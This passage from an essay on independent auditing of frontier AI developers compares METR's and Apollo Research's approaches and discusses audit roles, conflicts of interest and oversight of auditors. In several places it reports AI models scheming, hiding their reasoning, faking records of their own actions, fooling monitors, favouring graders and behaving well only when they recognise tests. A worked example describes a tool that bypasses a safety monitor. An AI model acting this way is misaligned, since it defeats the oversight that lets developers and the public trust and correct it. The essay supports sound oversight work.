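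Cotra's example is METR's Hugging Face investigation. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can now interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of this ideal because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says some of them were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

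### Apollo's case for testable claims

Five days after Cotra's essay, Apollo Research proposed that developers make specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* how a developer could argue that its model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Most of them worked at Apollo, but one worked at METR, so this isn't simply a dispute between the two organisations.

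Apollo Research wants developers to be able to make four claims, about training, tests, internal use and monitoring, before they continue building frontier models. It is now testing these claims at OpenAI. With claims like these, an evaluator knows what would count as a failure, and the developer is accountable if one occurs.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should do the checking. Developers debug their training mainly to make products work, so they may have no commercial reason to search for well-hidden scheming. Even a developer that searched thoroughly couldn't convince the public, because the proof would be secret. The paper proposes that an outsider examine the secret material and report only the conclusion.

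Under the norms that Apollo Research published in November 2025, every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and staff must justify making it more open. That is nearly the opposite of what Cotra wants. If an evaluator publishes only a conclusion, readers can't tell whether the investigation was any good. Apollo has since moved some way towards Cotra's position, because its two reports on OpenAI will explain its methods and limitations as well as its conclusions.

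### One claim, two investigations

Apollo's July post describes three kinds of check that an evaluator could use to test the claim that training did not reward a model for subverting its developer.

In a *checkpoint evaluation*, the evaluator tests copies of the model that the developer saved during training. The model might start behaving well only to protect its hidden goals, then learn to conceal this before training ends, so someone who tested only the finished model could miss it. But even a model that schemes in Apollo's tests may never have been rewarded for scheming in its real training.

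To find that out, the evaluator needs a *data inspection*, which covers the examples the model learned from, the tasks it practised on, how the developer scored them, and records of what the model did. Suppose Apollo found several attempts in which the model switched off a monitor and still got full marks. The claim would be false, and Apollo would want to know why, because a developer can repair one broken dataset fairly easily but would have much more trouble if hundreds of tasks each slightly encouraged the behaviour.

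In a *process review*, the evaluator asks what the developer did each time it saw a warning sign. A team that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on nicer-looking examples. This could be reasonable, but if the team keeps doing it, the model may gradually learn to hide its reasoning. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much of this training is too much.

The kind of investigation Cotra wants would start with a question, such as what the training had actually taught the model. The investigators might suspect that the model had learned to produce whatever its grader would score highly. They would compare checkpoints, vary the instructions, follow up on anything odd and publish enough detail for another company to repeat the experiments. METR's first assignment at OpenAI is fairly close to this, since the terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR revise its searches and experiments as it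 goes.

The two approaches could treat the same discovery very differently. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. This is worrying, but such a model hasn't necessarily subverted anyone. An evaluator who stuck closely to the claim might report finding no counterexample and mention the grader problem near the end. Cotra's investigators would probably lead with it. But they might never say whether OpenAI should have stopped the training, and OpenAI could read their report without changing anything.

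Making a claim easier to check can also narrow it. In October, Apollo's claim about testing was that strong evaluations "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". In OpenAI's description of the pilot, the claim became that these evaluations "do not elicit subversion". Apollo can check the newer version by running tests, but it establishes less about the model, which may behave well because it recognises the tests. Researchers don't yet know how to reliably infer the broad claim from the narrow one.

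Cotra therefore seems right that nobody could confirm the claim about training today. Refuting it is much easier, since a few clear examples of rewarded subversion would be enough whatever the state of the science. Stating claims also helps show where evidence is missing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argued that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as that they have considered every important threat. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers couldn't yet justify many of them. If a developer had to write that it *assumes* its tests would expose a scheming model, and couldn't say why, the public would learn something important and researchers would know what to work on.

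Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built, so the claim is only as reliable as those tests.

### Can compliance reviews start before the science is settled?

Cotra's warning covers both audits of compliance with safety policies and attempts to verify that models are safe, but it is much more convincing about attempts to verify safety. A developer can promise to do something without claiming that it will work, and a reviewer can check whether the developer did it. Here are some promises a developer might make about training.

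| Promise | What a reviewer could find out now | What would still need research |
|---|---|---|
| Test checkpoints at fixed intervals | Whether the tests ran on time | Whether they would expose a scheming model |
| Log every change to training made because of bad behaviour | Whether the log matches the training records | How many such changes are too many |
| Never train directly on the model's chain of thought | Whether the training code did so | Whether other training shaped the reasoning indirectly |
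| Never reward subversion | Whether a sample of records contains a rewarded attempt | Whether there are others, and what the model learned from them |

METR would not need a theory of scheming to tell the public that a company had broken its promise about intervals. A review could also help resolve the scientific questions. Apollo wants developers to log changes to training so that researchers can compare them, and thinks a common format is probably feasible. A company that expects an auditor to ask for its log is more likely to keep a complete one.

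Reviews could keep bad tests in use. If a company promised in 2026 to run a certain test for scheming, it could still pass its review in 2028 by running that test, even if every new model recognised it as a test. The company would have little reason to replace it, since a new test might produce an awkward result. Frameworks should state what each test is for and let the company switch to a better one if it explains the change. The reviewer should also be free to write that the company did what it promised but that nobody knows whether the test still works.

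### How auditing and research affect each other

Auditing can give researchers access that they would struggle to get otherwise. In its July post, Apollo says that developers don't want to show outsiders their training until the outsiders have good methods, but the outsiders can't develop good methods without seeing the training. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. An audit could give evaluators the same kind of access. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

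Auditors also come across problems that researchers might not think of, such as agents faking records of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can publish examples of such behaviour for others to use. METR has published MALT, a dataset of behaviours that undermine tests, including some that models showed without prompting. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to measure how reliably different monitors catch these behaviours.

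Research, in turn, helps auditors ask better questions. In its late 2025 progress report, METR described a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o after training directly against it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4o is about 25 times larger than that model. An auditor who knew about the experiment would ask whether the company's monitor was switched on and whether the company had ever trained a model against it.

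The same people often do both auditing and research. Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes were two of the three contributors to METR's October review, and both also contributed to the study of model capabilities that Kinniment and colleagues published a month later. METR managed both because the review was light. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. For five developers, that would mean at least 20 reports a year, or about one every two and a half weeks. With deadlines that frequent, staff would usually postpone any experiment that could wait.

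Confidentiality can hold back research too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models will keep other researchers from building on what might be Transluce's most interesting work. Apollo points out that some valuable secrets can be explained in a few sentences, and an evaluator can't unlearn them. Someone who has seen how Anthropic trains its models might later have a similar idea of their own and not know whether they're allowed to publish it.

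An evaluator that also does research has more to lose from upsetting a company. Apollo's joint studies with OpenAI depended on OpenAI's cooperation, so after a harsh audit OpenAI could refuse the next study as well as the next audit. The company's engineers might also be less willing to tell a research partner about a failed experiment if the same person will later audit the company. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the two jobs to different people and telling employees whether they are talking to a researcher or an auditor.

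How much research an evaluator loses depends on what it audits. METR or Apollo could learn a great deal from searching a training run for cases where the model was rewarded for subversion, but they couldn't yet give a firm verdict. Checking a year's release files for dates and signatures would allow a firm verdict but teach them very little about AI.

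## How could evaluators share the work with other auditors?

An evaluator that would rather study training runs than check release files could leave the files to someone else. METR or Apollo could lead an audit and hire people to do the paperwork, or supply the technical experts for an audit that a bigger firm leads. They could also only review developers' risk reports, or write methods for others to apply. The table shows who would sign the conclusion in each case and who would be responsible for it, though the exact liability would depend on the contracts and local law.

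| Evaluator's role | Who signs | Who answers for mistakes | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | The evaluator | The evaluator, for the whole audit | Lack of control over what the audit covers | Small staff, little audit experience, dependence on the developer |
| Technical expert in another firm's team | The lead firm | The lead firm, which can hold the evaluator to its contract | Missing audit skills, small staff | The lead firm's ties to the developer |
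| Reviewer of risk reports | The evaluator signs its review and the developer signs the report | Each for its own document | Small staff | Limited access to the records behind the report |
| Author of methods | The auditor or government that applies them | The auditor or government that applies them | Small staff, closeness to developers | Users who may lack the skill to apply them |

### Leading the audit

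Brundage and colleagues think a lead auditor should take responsibility for everything in an audit, including the work of any specialists it hires. If METR led an audit, it would be responsible for an accountant's check of the deployment register as well as its own tests. It could probably find an accountant, since Homewood and colleagues say the Big Four accounting firms occasionally work as subcontractors.

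Liability is a bigger problem. A developer whose share price fell after an honest but damaging report might sue, and even a case that METR won could use up money it had raised for research. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. They propose a *safe harbour*, a law protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It would have to give less than full immunity, or the developer and a careless auditor might both escape blame for the same harm.

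Personal ties to the developer are also more of a problem when an evaluator leads the audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer. Where a long cooling-off period is impractical, they suggest that people who recently worked for a frontier developer take narrow technical roles on an audit that someone else leads. Evaluators hire many such people, so this would let them use more of their staff.

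### Joining a larger firm's team

Homewood and colleagues set out three packages for a compliance review. A Big Four firm leads in all of them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluator | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and the like | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also walkthroughs, system logs and the models |
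| Criteria | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Some releases or training wait until it complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

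Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two cheaper packages for their first review. Companies can mix the options, but an evaluator would add little to a review of organisation charts. The minimalist package would almost certainly have missed both the April release and the weak test in the earlier examples, and the company could still have announced that a well-known accounting firm had reviewed it. A review seems worth an evaluator's time only if it covers at least the more ambitious package.

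If METR joined a team led by another firm and supplied two of the six people on each three-month review, yearly reviews of five developers would take 2.5 of its full-time staff instead of 7.5. The lead firm would also bring the experience of testing controls that METR lacks.

METR's freedom would depend on who hires it. If the developer hires the two firms separately, METR can publish its own conclusion, but each firm may assume that the other has checked something. Homewood and colleagues warn about this kind of blurred accountability. If the accounting firm hires METR, the accounting firm is clearly responsible, but it could tone down METR's findings or sign technical work it doesn't understand. A good compromise would be for the accounting firm to sign the whole report and for METR to sign the technical section and have the right to publish any disagreement.

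Working in teams also means sharing secrets more widely. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has had two incidents of its own, so a developer might reasonably prefer METR's staff to read sensitive records on the lead firm's systems.

### Reviewing reports and writing methods

METR already reviews risk reports, and three people can do a light review. It signs an opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, while the developer remains responsible for the evidence. But METR may have to take important answers on trust, as it did in 2025 when it wrote down the assumptions behind its review of Anthropic's pilot report.

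An auditor could check the assumptions on that list. For example, if METR assumed that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, the auditor could search the training records and interview the people who ran the training. METR would explain which answers mattered and what a suspicious record would look like. This would take little of METR's time and fix the main weakness of its reviews.

Writing methods for other auditors to use would keep evaluators furthest from the companies. For example, METR could publish a procedure for checking whether a monitor covers all of a developer's agents, and the European AI Office or an accounting firm could use it on every developer. Whoever applied the procedure would be responsible for the result, so METR would mainly risk its reputation.

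But a method can stop working, for example if a developer trains a model on a published test. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest planting *canary data*, distinctive text that later shows whether a model has seen the test. They also point out that standards usually take years to change while AI changes in months, so they want standards to set the goals of an audit and leave the procedures flexible. Someone would still have to notice when a procedure had stopped working, and an auditor who had only learned to follow it might not. Evaluators therefore need to take part in some real audits, even if their main job is writing methods.

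### Who would check the auditors?

The head of Schellman asked who would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues had already proposed an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would give final approval to its standards. It could fine bad auditors or take away their accreditation. To judge an audit's quality, it could have another auditor repeat the work with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

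Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the board. Many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

Setting up such a body could take years because it would need new laws. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors. These would measure, among other things, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

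They also propose an accreditation programme. The basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could then add specialties such as biosecurity or alignment. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work. The programme could also train academics, who have many of the necessary skills and are less likely to have worked for a developer.

A certification programme could sensibly start with audit methods, which other industries already know how to teach and examine. A certificate in alignment testing would be premature because even METR and Apollo can't reliably tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The evaluators who set up the programme might also make it easy for themselves and hard for newcomers, so outsiders should help set the exams.

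Neither proposal would stop a developer from choosing a friendly auditor. American companies still choose and pay the auditors that the oversight board inspects. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but developers were still hiring their own evaluators that autumn.

### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

The largest test of shared evaluation so far began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

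That totals about $400 million a year, more than three times the highest earlier estimate for reviewing five developers. Accenture could also send more people to a busy audit without stopping its other work, which METR can't do.

Accenture's size also gives it some financial independence. Auditors in other fields are usually expected to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. Accenture probably won't come close to those levels with Anthropic, but an evaluator with only a few developers as clients would struggle to stay below them.

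Accenture's expertise is less certain. Homewood and colleagues class it as a consulting firm, a group they rate high on risk management and handling sensitive information but low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. Those ratings describe consulting firms in general in 2025 and may be too low for a specialist business like Faculty. Still, the tasks that Anthropic announced are mostly model testing, where evaluators such as METR and Apollo have a stronger record. Accenture's size would be more useful for tracing hundreds of releases through a company's records.

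Commercial ties are the most serious problem. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture sells services based on Claude, including a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. If Accenture found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising the model behind services it sells.

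In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture clearly doesn't meet. The Forum has its own interest in this rule, since its members could get more work if developers followed it. In October Anthropic set a looser condition that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that condition, but a firm can want to protect a profitable partnership without depending on it.

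Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Stanciuc, it explained that neither exists yet. Investors seem to have seen the deal as good business, since Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

Replacing Accenture with a Big Four firm wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic names Deloitte and PwC as members of its partner network and is helping PwC train and certify 30,000 staff on Claude. PwC is also starting a finance business built on the model. Either firm would have much the same conflict as Accenture if it led an audit of Anthropic, so the packages that Homewood and colleagues recommend should also include a rule that the lead firm can't sell the products of the developer it audits. The specialist evaluators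 have ties too, as Bak-Coleman shows, but METR at least doesn't earn money when a business buys Claude.

Accenture could still be useful at Anthropic in a supporting role. It knows how businesses use Claude, so it could help find safeguards that fail in ordinary office work, but someone without a stake in selling Claude should sign the conclusion. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, so hiring Accenture shouldn't let it shift the blame if something goes wrong.

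### Dividing up one commitment

Homewood and colleagues give an example goal, keeping a model's safety case accurate after release, and list five controls that could support it. If a developer promised to meet this goal, an accounting firm that doesn't sell the developer's models could lead the review and hire METR for the technical work.

| Control | The accounting firm checks | METR checks |
|---|---|---|
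| Two staff members monitor the safety case | Whether both held the job all year | Whether they would recognise evidence against the case |
| The on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents | Whether staff followed it in a random sample of incidents | Whether any incident that staff dismissed contradicts the case |
| Product managers sort feedback from users | Whether serious complaints reached the right people | Whether the complaints reveal behaviour that the case rules out |
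| Staff review the threat models every quarter | Whether four reviews took place on time | Whether the reviews took account of the model's new abilities |
| Staff meet to discuss the case after each release | Whether the meetings match the register of releases | Whether the case still describes the latest version |

The accounting firm finds that staff held every meeting on time and followed every procedure. METR notices that the safety case relies on a monitor reading everything the model does. METR gets the model to break a rule through a programming tool the company gave it in May, and the monitor doesn't react. The staff who met after the May release hadn't realised that the tool bypassed the monitor.

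All five controls operated as written, but the company broke its promise because its safety case was wrong from May onwards. METR signs the section that explains the test. The accounting firm signs the overall finding that the company did not comply, and is responsible for its decision to rely on METR's work. If the firm thought the test was too weak to support that finding, it would have to explain why and still publish METR's section.

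Under the more ambitious package, the company could have agreed in advance to hold back its next release until it corrected a failure like this. It would then have to extend the monitor to the new tool or rewrite the safety case so that it didn't rely on the monitor. METR would repeat its test on the corrected system, and the accounting firm would check that the version METR tested was the one the company released.
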